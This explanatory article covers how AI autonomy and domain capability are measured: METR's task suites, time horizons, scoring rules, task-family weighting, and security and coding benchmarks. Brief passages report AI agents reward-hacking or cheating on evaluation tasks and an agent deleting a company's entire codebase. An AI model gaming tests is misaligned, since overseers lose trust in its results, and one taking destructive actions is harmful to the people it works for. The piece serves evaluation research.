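# Measuring the general autonomy of AI models and their strengths in single domains

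## What general autonomy and domain capability mean

AI developers, governments and independent testing groups evaluate AI models to find out how much they can do on their own. Some evaluations draw their tasks from a single domain, or field of work, such as computer security, software engineering or computer use. Others measure general autonomy, which is the ability to complete long, multi-step tasks without human help across many kinds of work. A model's results can differ greatly between the two kinds of evaluation.

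GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a recent example. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a multi-step workflow.

These figures are OpenAI's own. The announcement gives no human scores for either test, so the two percentages have no common scale. A student can score 98% on an easy exam and 41% on a hard one without being better at the first subject. Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench is much lower than its mathematics score, but it was the highest AutomationBench score that OpenAI listed. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%.

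Gaps of this size also occur within a single domain, so "good at security" can be a loose description of a model. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and Astra scored 100% on it. But older vulnerabilities may have appeared in a model's training data, so OpenAI built a second version using vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Prior exposure may not explain the whole drop, since the newer vulnerabilities could also be harder to exploit.

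### Tasks, scores and agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. AA-AnalystAgent, for instance, uses real spreadsheets and reports. In one task, described in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026), the model gets expenditure reports from California's Medicaid programme, a public health insurance scheme, and must choose the figures it needs to work out how much the programme spent on medical transport.

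A model's score depends on the scoring rule as well as the task. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, answered 62.5% of the benchmark's questions correctly on all five independent attempts. Under this rule, a question the model got right four times out of five counts as a failure. If each attempt counted separately, the same answers could give an average as high as 92.5%. On one test of legal work, a single invented citation reduces the score for the whole assignment to zero, while Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, has a measure that gives partial credit.

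Most tests of autonomy run the model as an agent, which means connecting it to tools and running it in a loop so that it can take many steps towards a goal without human intervention. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no widely accepted definition of the term. It quotes OpenAI, which stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, and Anthropic, which stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that calls one tool and a program that pursues a goal for hours can both be called agents, though they need quite different tests.

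The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its context and runs the loop. Choosing a good scaffold is part of elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, scaffold and computing budget. This choice can make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an agent into an unfamiliar game-like environment with no instructions. Business Standard reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* that Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, while the same model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which removes that reasoning after every move.

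Human testers solve essentially all of the ARC-AGI-3 environments, so the two scores have a reference point that the AutomationBench figure lacks. A human baseline is a skilled person's measured attempt at a task, which evaluators use to set the task's length or difficulty.

A task family is a group of tasks built on one template or setting. Suppose a tester wrote a version of the Medicaid task for each of the fifty US states. A model that could handle the California reports would probably handle most of the others, and a model that misread one would misread many. The fifty results would therefore be much weaker evidence than results from fifty unrelated tasks.

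### Skill, length and breadth

When people call a model capable, they often don't separate three questions: how well it performs at a kind of work, how long it can work without help, and how many kinds of work this holds for. OpenAI's Charter covers all three when it defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Business Standard).

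*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats autonomy, generality and intelligence as separate properties. Its example is a robotic lawn mower, which has a lot of autonomy but little generality or intelligence. The mower can work all afternoon unsupervised, but it only cuts grass. A model with a high score in mathematics is almost the reverse case. The score shows great skill at one kind of work, but by itself it is little evidence of whether the model could run a week-long project.

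Even within one domain, an agent that does well on short tasks may do poorly on long ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with a lack of skill for any single step. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a survey of where people keep an advantage over AI, cites a comparison from the same period between agents and human experts on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The best agents scored roughly four times as high as the experts with a budget of two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours. Models have improved a great deal since, but a tester who had looked only at the two-hour results would have badly misjudged the longer work.

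"How long" also needs defining, because an agent's running time is a poor guide to what it can do. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI estimated that Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. METR therefore measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. A model's time horizon, as METR defines it, is the length of task that the model is predicted to complete with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

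Evaluators of general autonomy try to measure an ability, but "autonomy" is also used in a sense that has more to do with permission. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes a scale with five levels. At level 0 a system only answers direct prompts. At level 1 it uses tools while a person confirms, at level 2 it carries out plans with human checkpoints, and at level 3 it works for extended periods with delegated authority over outside actions. At level 4 it can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment. A company can give a mediocre model level 3 access or keep a very able one at level 1. Both kinds of autonomy matter when something goes wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recounts that in July 2025 an AI agent deleted a software company's entire codebase.

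There is no standard way to divide work into domains, so a model could look broad under one division and narrow under another. For example, one survey that Lassiter and Bent describe sorts agent tests both by environment (code, web, operating system, mobile, science and games) and by capability (planning, self-reflection, interaction and memory, plus a category for general tests).

### Capability profiles and the jagged frontier

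A capability profile reports a model's scores separately for each domain or ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), a report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, gives part of such a profile. The agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs finished models for users. These tasks all come from one company, and most outsiders would put them in a single domain.

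A profile can be reduced to one figure by taking its highest score (the peak), its average (the mean) or its lowest score (the weakest-domain score). In OpenAI's fragment, the peak is the score for monitoring and the lowest is the score for serving code, while the mean describes none of the three kinds of work. Which summary to use depends on the decision. If one dangerous skill is enough to cause harm, a low average is weak evidence of safety. The weakest-domain score matters when a job needs every skill in the profile, because one weak skill may stop the work however high the other scores are.

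Researchers call an uneven profile "jagged". The phrase "jagged frontier" goes back to a 2023 study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues and describes an irregular boundary. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) summarizes the idea as large gains from AI on tasks inside the frontier and worse results on tasks beyond it. This boundary is a problem for users because it does not follow human ideas of easy and hard.

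The word is central to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed. The report lists strengths that include answering expert-level science questions and winning gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where models solved five of six problems in July 2025. The weaknesses it lists are in tasks most people would consider easier, such as counting the objects in an image, reasoning about physical space and recovering from a basic error in the middle of a long workflow. A pop-up advertisement could disrupt an entire web task. The report also cites a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture, so performance can be uneven even within what looks like one skill.

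Bengio and colleagues argue that this variation makes it difficult to assess general-purpose AI with a single metric. They also describe a related "evaluation gap", in which systems often perform impressively in controlled tests but less well in real conditions. Some tests are out of date, some cover a narrow set of tasks, and some contain questions that were in the models' training data. In one study, an agent wrote working code, but people still had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before a real project could use it. Results also change with the exact prompt and examples, which makes it hard to prove that a model *cannot* do something dangerous. Because the field has no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities, policymakers have to combine results from disparate benchmarks to understand what AI can do.

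A capability profile needs a date, because part of that February 2026 assessment is already out of date. Bengio and colleagues listed mathematics that requires novel insight among the things that most experts thought AI could not do. In September, OpenAI published a proof, produced with Astra's help, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart. The best earlier bound was 240. The assessment of household work, which was on the same list, has held up better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports, from Stanford's AI Index for 2026, that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

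### One number or many

Researchers disagree about how much the unevenness matters. On one view, a single general ability drives most scores. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and statisticians call the shared dimension behind such a pattern a general factor. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Naam calls it a general "IQ" score in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and gives a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had tested, about five points on the index corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. If that relation held everywhere, evaluators could estimate a model's autonomy from its overall score, and testing each domain separately would add little.

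Some evidence from workplace tasks points the same way. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026) found that failures cluster by capability level. Weaker models fail at fundamentals, while stronger ones are limited by their common-sense reasoning. This is roughly what one would expect if models gained capabilities in the same order.

The opposing view is that domains differ too much for one number to guide decisions. Naam himself holds this view, at least for forecasts. He estimates that the task lengths the index implies at 80% success are more than thirty times those agents manage in real work at OpenAI and Google, and he suspects that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a machine can grade them. METR's latest results partly support him. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November.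 The new tests included work that calls for judgement, and models did much less well on it than on coding, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* that scores can rank models but cannot show how much better one model is than another. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that one point on a benchmark or index is the same increase in ability anywhere on its scale. A small difference in score could therefore reflect a large difference in capability, or the reverse.

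These positions conflict less than they seem to, because much of the case for a general ability concerns differences *between models*, while jaggedness concerns differences *between tasks* for one model, and both can be large at once. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated profiles for several AI systems across eight abilities and found them broadly similar in shape but different in overall level. A single number would rank those systems fairly well, but it would not show that language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities in nearly every system, or that planning actions, which long unaided work depends on, was among the weakest.

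## How test tasks are built in engineering, security and machine learning

Every score in a capability profile, and every overall figure that combines such scores, is based on specific tasks. The task writer decides what the agent gets, what counts as success and whose working time sets the difficulty, and each of these decisions can change a model's score. METR's tasks are a good first example because METR has described how it makes them and one suite covers software engineering, machine learning and security.

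### From an idea to a score

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR task called "munge_data". The agent gets example files and must infer the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a Python script that does the conversion. A skilled person needs about 56 minutes.

A task of this kind has three parts. The instructions run from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs. The starter resources are the code, data or documents that the agent needs, which in a conversion task are the example files. The scoring function is a program that gives the finished work a score between 0 and 1. For a conversion task, it could run the agent's script on new files and compare the results with the right answers. The scoring function has to be consistent with the instructions. If it requires a date format that the instructions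 and examples never show, a good script will fail, and the agent will wrongly appear to lack skill.

The task must also be a single, connected piece of work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems, which METR would count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times because many people could divide them up. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

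The agent works inside a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, where it can run Python and type commands. No task in the suite needs a mouse, which suits models that are better with text than with images but leaves out a lot of ordinary office work.

METR measures how long a task takes by paying professionals to do it. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR records their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and pays bonuses for finishing and for being faster than the others. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR (2026) estimates that using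 ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer.

Failed attempts do not count towards a task's length. Of the 558 human attempts Kwa and colleagues had at their longer tasks, 286 succeeded. They dropped the rest because people sometimes gave up out of boredom, or because they could earn more by moving on to another task, and neither is good evidence of how hard the task is for a model. But the rule makes difficult tasks look shorter. If two of five people finish a task in three hours and the other three are still stuck after eight, the recorded length is three hours. On the longest tasks, the success rate was often below half, so Kwa and colleagues are less confident in those lengths.

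The recorded time for a task is also the time a newcomer needs. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code to fix a handful of real issues from one of METR's own repositories. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. A task that METR records as taking about 80 minutes may therefore take only five for the person who would normally do it.

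Before using a task, METR has at least one person complete it to confirm that it is possible. This does not catch every fault. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed 53 others. Some of the changes only corrected the figure for how long a task takes a person. Most of the rest dealt with confusing descriptions, errors in scoring functions, or tasks that were easy to "reward-hack", which means getting the score without doing the intended work.

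Before running the agent on the test tasks, METR tries the model on a small development set, where staff choose a scaffold and fix problems unrelated to the model's ability. They keep these tasks separate from the test set so that the adjustments are not tailored to the test. The agent then makes six independent attempts at each test task, within limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs before it settles the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

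METR gives a run a score of zero if it judges that the model cheated. This is reasonable, but it makes a zero harder to interpret. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, an independent analysis of METR's data, points out that a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly.

### HCAST, RE-Bench and SWAA

Munge_data belongs to HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a set of 189 tasks in machine learning engineering, security, software engineering and general reasoning. METR collected 563 human baselines for these tasks, which took more than 1,500 hours.

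The tasks vary in subject and length. One of the simplest is looking up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes about a minute. In one family of reasoning tasks, the agent constructs crossword puzzles of different sizes. In a security task, the agent may have to find a hidden string of text in a practice contest. One software task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30, which takes a person about eight hours. A machine learning task may involve a subtle bug in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models.

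METR wanted HCAST to contain realistic work that someone with a few years of experience could do, rather than the hardest possible tasks. A model that fails an HCAST task has therefore usually failed at something fairly ordinary for a professional. METR keeps most of the tasks private to reduce the chance that models train on them.

RE-Bench has seven tasks in machine learning research engineering, each of which METR rates at eight hours of work. The tasks have no single right answer. In one, the agent must make a training script run as fast as possible without changing what it does. In another, it must restore as much performance as it can to a deliberately damaged language model. In a third, it must use small training runs to predict the best design for a much larger one.

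The third part, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), has 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. A typical task is to pick, from four file names, the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these tasks to measure progress among early models, which failed almost everything in HCAST. It drafted 71 questions without trying any model on them, then dropped those that more than one person got wrong. Some are multiple choice, and a model can get a quarter of those right by guessing.

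Kwa and colleagues used 97 HCAST tasks, all seven RE-Bench tasks and all 66 SWAA tasks. The results for three models depend heavily on which of these task sets a tester looks at.

| Part of the original suite | Tasks | Human time | GPT-4 (first version) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1–30 seconds | 98% | 100% | not reported |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute–30 hours | 23% | 58% | 65% |
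| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | 0% | 4% | 40% |

A test can distinguish between models only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for them. Among older models, for example, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet perform almost identically on SWAA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 perform similarly on HCAST but differ by a factor of ten on RE-Bench.

The January 2026 version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, added 73 more HCAST tasks and removed 15 tasks, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. The strongest models can do most of the shorter tasks, so their results depend heavily on the tasks whose lengths METR knows least well. METR warns that it cannot reliably measure above 16 hours with this suite.

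METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% between the two versions of its task suite, while its estimate for one GPT-4 model fell by 57%. METR attributes most such changes to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and a smaller part to new software for running the tests.

A suite can cover several domains but have little variety among tasks of a particular length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. Six of these took between two and four hours, and most of the six were security contests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the six, although it succeeded at almost 60% of tasks between one and two hours. The critique speculates that Anthropic, the model's developer, had held back from training it on security skills. Whatever the reason,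 for tasks of two to four hours, a measure of general autonomy was largely a measure of security skill, and a developer could have raised its model's figure by training on security contests.

One of the METR paper's authors replied that the small number and limited range of tasks were among their own main concerns. The number is small mainly because of cost. In a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, an author wrote that METR had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

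### Software: repairing code and rebuilding programs

Most of METR's tasks start from a small, self-contained problem. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of software engineering, instead uses real bug reports from large open-source projects such as Django, a toolkit for building websites. The agent gets the project's code and the report, and must change the code to pass a set of automated tests.

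These tasks come from real work, but most are short. Annotators sorted the benchmark's tasks by how long an engineer with a few hours' experience of the project would need, and put only three in the group above four hours. These estimates can also be too low. When METR gave contractors four tasks labelled "under 15 minutes", the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

Automatic tests can also reject good work. A bug can often be fixed in several reasonable ways, and tests written with one fix in mind may reject the others. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which make up 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of the 138 (about 82 problems, or one in six across the whole benchmark) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

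Faulty tests lower a model's score, while earlier exposure raises it. Nobody can simply subtract one effect from the other, and OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

In the MirrorCode benchmark, an agent must rebuild an entire program without seeing the original source code. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original, including on tests the agent never sees. Most coding benchmarks concentrate on shorter jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding one feature, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. The 25 target programs range from small command-line tools to programs for bioinformatics, cryptography and data compression. Epoch AI developed the benchmark with METR, which also funded it (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*).

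The mid-2026 results look very different from those on repair tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56%, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, but every model failed the most complex programs. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, reports that Opus 4.7 rebuilt one program in 14 hours for $251, a job that METR and Epoch AI think would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The best models a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool.

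Even the low end of that estimate is far beyond the 16 hours at which METR's main suite stops being reliable. But two weeks of MirrorCode work differs from two weeks of most long projects, because the original program already defines everything the software should do. In most long projects, somebody has to find out what users want, choose between conflicting requests and decide when the result is good enough. According to *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, METR has suggested two explanations for why agents do better on MirrorCode than on its own suite. The tasks have a precise specification that an agent can check its work against, and AI companies may already train their models on similar tasks.

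MirrorCode tasks are long but leave the agent few decisions to make. SWE-bench Verified repairs are usually short, though the agent has to understand a large body of code that other people wrote. A model could therefore do well on either benchmark without being able to run a software project for a month.

### Security: single challenges and simulated networks

Many security tests take their tasks from "capture the flag" contests, where players find a weakness in a practice system and use it to retrieve a secret string, the flag. Scoring only requires checking whether the agent submitted the right string. *Cybench* (2024) took 40 such challenges from four competitions and measured the difficulty of each by how long the first successful team took, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours.

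An hour in Cybench differs from an hour in HCAST. For HCAST, METR averages the times of the contractors who succeeded, while Cybench uses the fastest team's time in a contest, and the largest of its four competitions had 4,493 teams. A challenge that took the fastest team an hour might take an ordinary professional most of a day, so any scale that combines the two kinds of task has to allow for the difference.

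Test tasks also need to cover a suitable range of lengths. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) wanted to estimate a time horizon for security work, but contest problems alone were too long for older models. So he combined three sets of them with two sets of very short terminal tasks, including 200 of his own that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Like SWAA, the short tasks give weak models something they can do.

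A contest challenge is isolated, and the player knows that it contains a weakness and roughly where to look. An attacker in a real network would have to work this out and use what they learned at one point to make progress at another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses simulated networks to test models on this longer kind of work. A complete attack on one of these networks takes 32 steps.

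With so many steps, the scoring rule greatly affects how agents compare. An agent that has a 90% chance of passing each step and must stop at its first failure will complete all 32 steps in only about 3% of attempts, but it will average almost 9 steps. Under the same rule, an agent with a 99% chance at each step will finish about 72% of the time and average about 27 steps. The second agent therefore scores about three times as high on average steps completed, but more than twenty times as high on full completions.

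These figures only illustrate the effect, because real steps differ in difficulty and real agents can often recover from a failure. Counting completed steps gives a better early warning, since it shows progress long before any agent can finish, while counting full completions more directly measures whether an agent could carry out an attack alone.

### Machine learning: open scores against expert work

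Research tasks often have no natural end point; a training script, for example, can always run a little faster. For RE-Bench, METR told its experts to get the best result they could in eight hours, and set the pass mark at the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. An agent that falls just short of this mark fails the task. The experts could use AI tools, so the mark may be higher than an unaided person would reach.

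Pass-or-fail scoring gives the same result to an agent that gets 95% of the way to the expert score and one that breaks the script in its first minute. Kwa and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with partial credit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was then nearly two hours, compared with about one hour under pass-or-fail scoring. They think partial credit captures more of what happens on the eight-hour tasks but overstates the ability of recent models, because getting half marks on most tasks is easier than matching a person half the time.

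Comparing agents with experts requires fixing the goal in advance. RE-Bench specifies which number the agent should improve, whereas researchers spend much of their time deciding what is worth improving. METR has tried to test some of that work with newer tasks that call for judgement. RE-Bench also has only seven tasks, so an agent that has seen a good solution to one of them could score up to 14 percentage points higher.

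### How the design affects the result

A program scores every task in METR's suite. This makes it easy to score thousands of runs consistently, but it works only when the task writer can describe a correct answer in advance. The tasks therefore tend to be clear and self-contained. They rarely involve other people or changing conditions, and a single mistake seldom ruins the work.

To see how much the suite differs from ordinary work, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 features that make a task "messy", such as a novel situation, a limited resource or irreversible mistakes. They gave each HCAST and RE-Bench task one point per feature. The average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, while they estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. After controlling for task length, each extra point was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in models' success rate.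 The size of this effect is uncertain because they chose the features partly by expecting models to struggle with them. Still, the result suggests that a high score on this suite would overstate how well an agent does on messier work of the same length.

Training can widen this gap. Developers can use tasks that a program can score to train models by trial and error, and AI companies do a great deal of such training. METR (2026) points out that evaluators would need to make automatically scored tasks more realistic than the companies' own training tasks to completely avoid overstating models' abilities.

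Human scoring avoids some of these problems, but to be reliable it needs reviewers who know the project well, and they are usually scarce. For the issues from METR's own repository, people graded each solution as they would review a colleague's work. The maintainers' grades correlated at 88–91%, but the contractors' at only 50–60%.

Small details of a task also matter, and a change that slows people down can help a model. In one HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a collection of documents. Kwa and colleagues made the task messier by replacing file and folder names with meaningless ones and giving less information about where to look. People then took 53 minutes instead of 24, so the task became about twice as long by METR's measure. But the success rate of o1, an OpenAI model, rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly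 that phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

### When one family fills the test

Task families exist partly because evaluators save effort by reusing tasks. *Bounty*, METR's public call for new tasks, says that METR's staff can often turn one hard task into easier ones by giving more guidance, supplying part of the solution or reducing the requirements. This produces several tasks for little more work than one, but their results tend to be correlated.

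A test might have 20 tasks, of which 16 are versions of one security puzzle and the other four have nothing in common with it or with each other. If model A solves only the puzzles and model B solves only the other four tasks, a plain average gives A 80% and B 20%, though A may have only one skill and B has four.

Kwa and colleagues reduce this effect by giving each task a weight of 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks in its family. Each of the 16 puzzles gets a weight of 1/4, so together they count as much as four unrelated tasks. A weight of 1/*n* would be stricter, making the whole family count as one task.

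| Weight of each task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 80% | 20% |
| 1/√*n* | 50% | 50% |
| 1/*n* | 20% | 80% |

The change of weights alone has reversed the ranking. Which rule is right depends on how similar the puzzles are. If they all need the same trick, 1/*n* is closer to the truth. If they share a setting but need different ideas, 1/*n* discards good evidence. The square root is a somewhat arbitrary compromise. Kwa and colleagues tried the alternatives and found that their long-run trend changed little, but the order of two models with different strengths could still depend on the weights.

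The 30 tasks on Epoch AI's MirrorCode leaderboard consist of 15 programs, each of which the agent has to rebuild in two programming languages. A model that can work out how a program behaves has done much of the work for both versions. The 30 results probably provide more evidence than 15 independent results would, but clearly less than 30 would.

### Domain knowledge or general skill

A label such as "security" describes where a task came from, so a model can fail a security task without lacking security knowledge. In one contest task that Kwa and colleagues examined, agents had to open a file without knowing its text encoding, the system it uses to store characters. They often guessed wrong, then tried one encoding after another. The researchers never saw an agent run the standard command that would have identified the encoding. The agents failed to look for information, which could have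 happened in any domain.

The issues from METR's own code show the difference between people and models more directly. The models of the time knew the project's tools, which the contractors often didn't, but they had trouble with the larger body of code. The easiest issue, adding simple comments to ten files, took the maintainers less than five minutes, but the three models that METR tried failed it every time in about 30 runs. More programming knowledge probably wouldn't have helped the models much.

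Comparisons between older and newer models also suggest that general skills matter in these tasks. Kwa and colleagues classified failed runs and found that GPT-4 kept repeating an action that did not work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for the newer o1. Newer models improved especially on training machine learning models, analysing compiled programs and security contests, which all need specialist knowledge. But the improvements reviewers saw in these runs were mostly general, such as recovering from mistakes, using tools properly and reasoning more carefully.

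The shortest tasks probably come closest to testing knowledge alone, because a person who answers a SWAA question in three seconds has no time to plan or recover from an error. Contest challenges and RE-Bench need more specialist knowledge, but they also take hours of trial and error. MirrorCode probably depends most on sustained, careful work, though rebuilding a compression program is hard without knowledge of compression.

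Attempts to separate these ingredients using existing data have had little success. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* had GPT-5.4 rate HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on about 25 features, including whether a task was pure software engineering and whether it resembled common training material. The analysis then looked for features associated with four recent models doing unusually well or badly for a task's length. Almost none showed a clear effect. The author still believes that models have distinct strengths, and attributes the null result mainly to the limits of the method and to the tasks being too similar.

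An experiment could separate missing specialist knowledge from weak general autonomy better than labels do. METR already makes easier versions of hard tasks by adding guidance, and an evaluator could compare an agent's results on both versions to find out what it lacks. If a page explaining the specialist technique raises success on a security task from 10% to 80%, the agent was mostly missing knowledge. If the page makes no difference, but the agent succeeds once a person divides the work into short stages, the agent is weak at managing long tasks, and this weakness is likely to show up in other domains.

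## How results become a time horizon

For each task in its suite, METR knows how often the agent passed and how long the task takes a skilled person. It fits a curve to the agent's success rate against human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%.

### The curve

Kwa and colleagues predict the probability *p* that an agent will complete a task with this formula:

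*p* = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* = *β* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and *β* (beta) is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The constant e is about 2.718. METR has a value for *t* before the agent starts, and estimates *h* and *β* from the agent's results.

The part in brackets is the number of doublings from the task's length to the agent's horizon. If the horizon is 120 minutes, it equals 2 for a 30-minute task and −2 for an eight-hour task. Each doubling of task length therefore counts equally, whether from 15 to 30 minutes or from four to eight hours. This suited the original data fairly well, since human time, measured in doublings, accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in models' average success. The main irregularity was a sudden drop in success at about one minute,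 where the tasks change from the very short SWAA ones to those in HCAST.

The first half of the formula, called the logistic function, turns *x* into a probability between 0 and 1. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, *x* is 0 and *p* is one half, whatever the slope. For an 80% chance, *x* has to be about 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4). Solving for *t* gives:

80% horizon = *h* × 2^(−1.386/*β*)

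Two agents with the same 50% horizon of 120 minutes can have different 80% horizons. The 80% horizon is about 24 minutes for an agent with a slope of 0.6 and about 46 minutes for one with a slope of 1.0.

| Human time for the task | Predicted success, slope 0.6 | Predicted success, slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
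| 4 hours | 35% | 27% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 12% |

Both agents would appear on a chart as "two hours". The second agent is the better choice for someone with many half-hour jobs, because it would fail about half as often. The first is better for an eight-hour job if a failed attempt matters little. Among the models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

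METR sometimes writes the 80% formula as *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), which assumes natural logarithms. The slope of 0.6 then becomes about 0.87, and the answer is still 24 minutes.

### Fitting it to the results

A computer searches for the values of *h* and *β* that make the agent's actual results most probable. Each task adds this amount to the total that the computer tries to maximise:

*w* × [*S* × ln *p* + (1 − *S*) × ln(1 − *p*)]

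*S* is the share of attempts the agent passed, ln is the natural logarithm, and *w* is the weight 1/√*n*, which keeps large task families from dominating.

This rule heavily penalises confident mistakes. Ignoring the weights, if an agent always fails a task, the total falls by 1.6 if the curve gave it an 80% chance of success, and by 6.9 if the curve gave it a 99.9% chance. A few failures on very easy tasks can therefore force a flatter curve that doesn't predict near-certain success on any task. For a strong agent, a flatter curve also falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the headline figure.

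METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizons as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Educational testing uses a similar method called item response theory, which estimates each question's difficulty from the answers of everyone who takes the test. METR uses human time as the difficulty instead, so an agent's horizon is expressed in minutes and doesn't depend on which other agents METR has tested. But the method depends on longer tasks being harder for models too, which isn't always true. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the time horizon paper's main authors, mentions SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software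 jobs on which OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and models' success. Price should be a decent guide to the hours involved, and Kwa doesn't know why there was no correlation. If success hardly changes with task length, the curve is almost flat and the point where it crosses 50% means very little.

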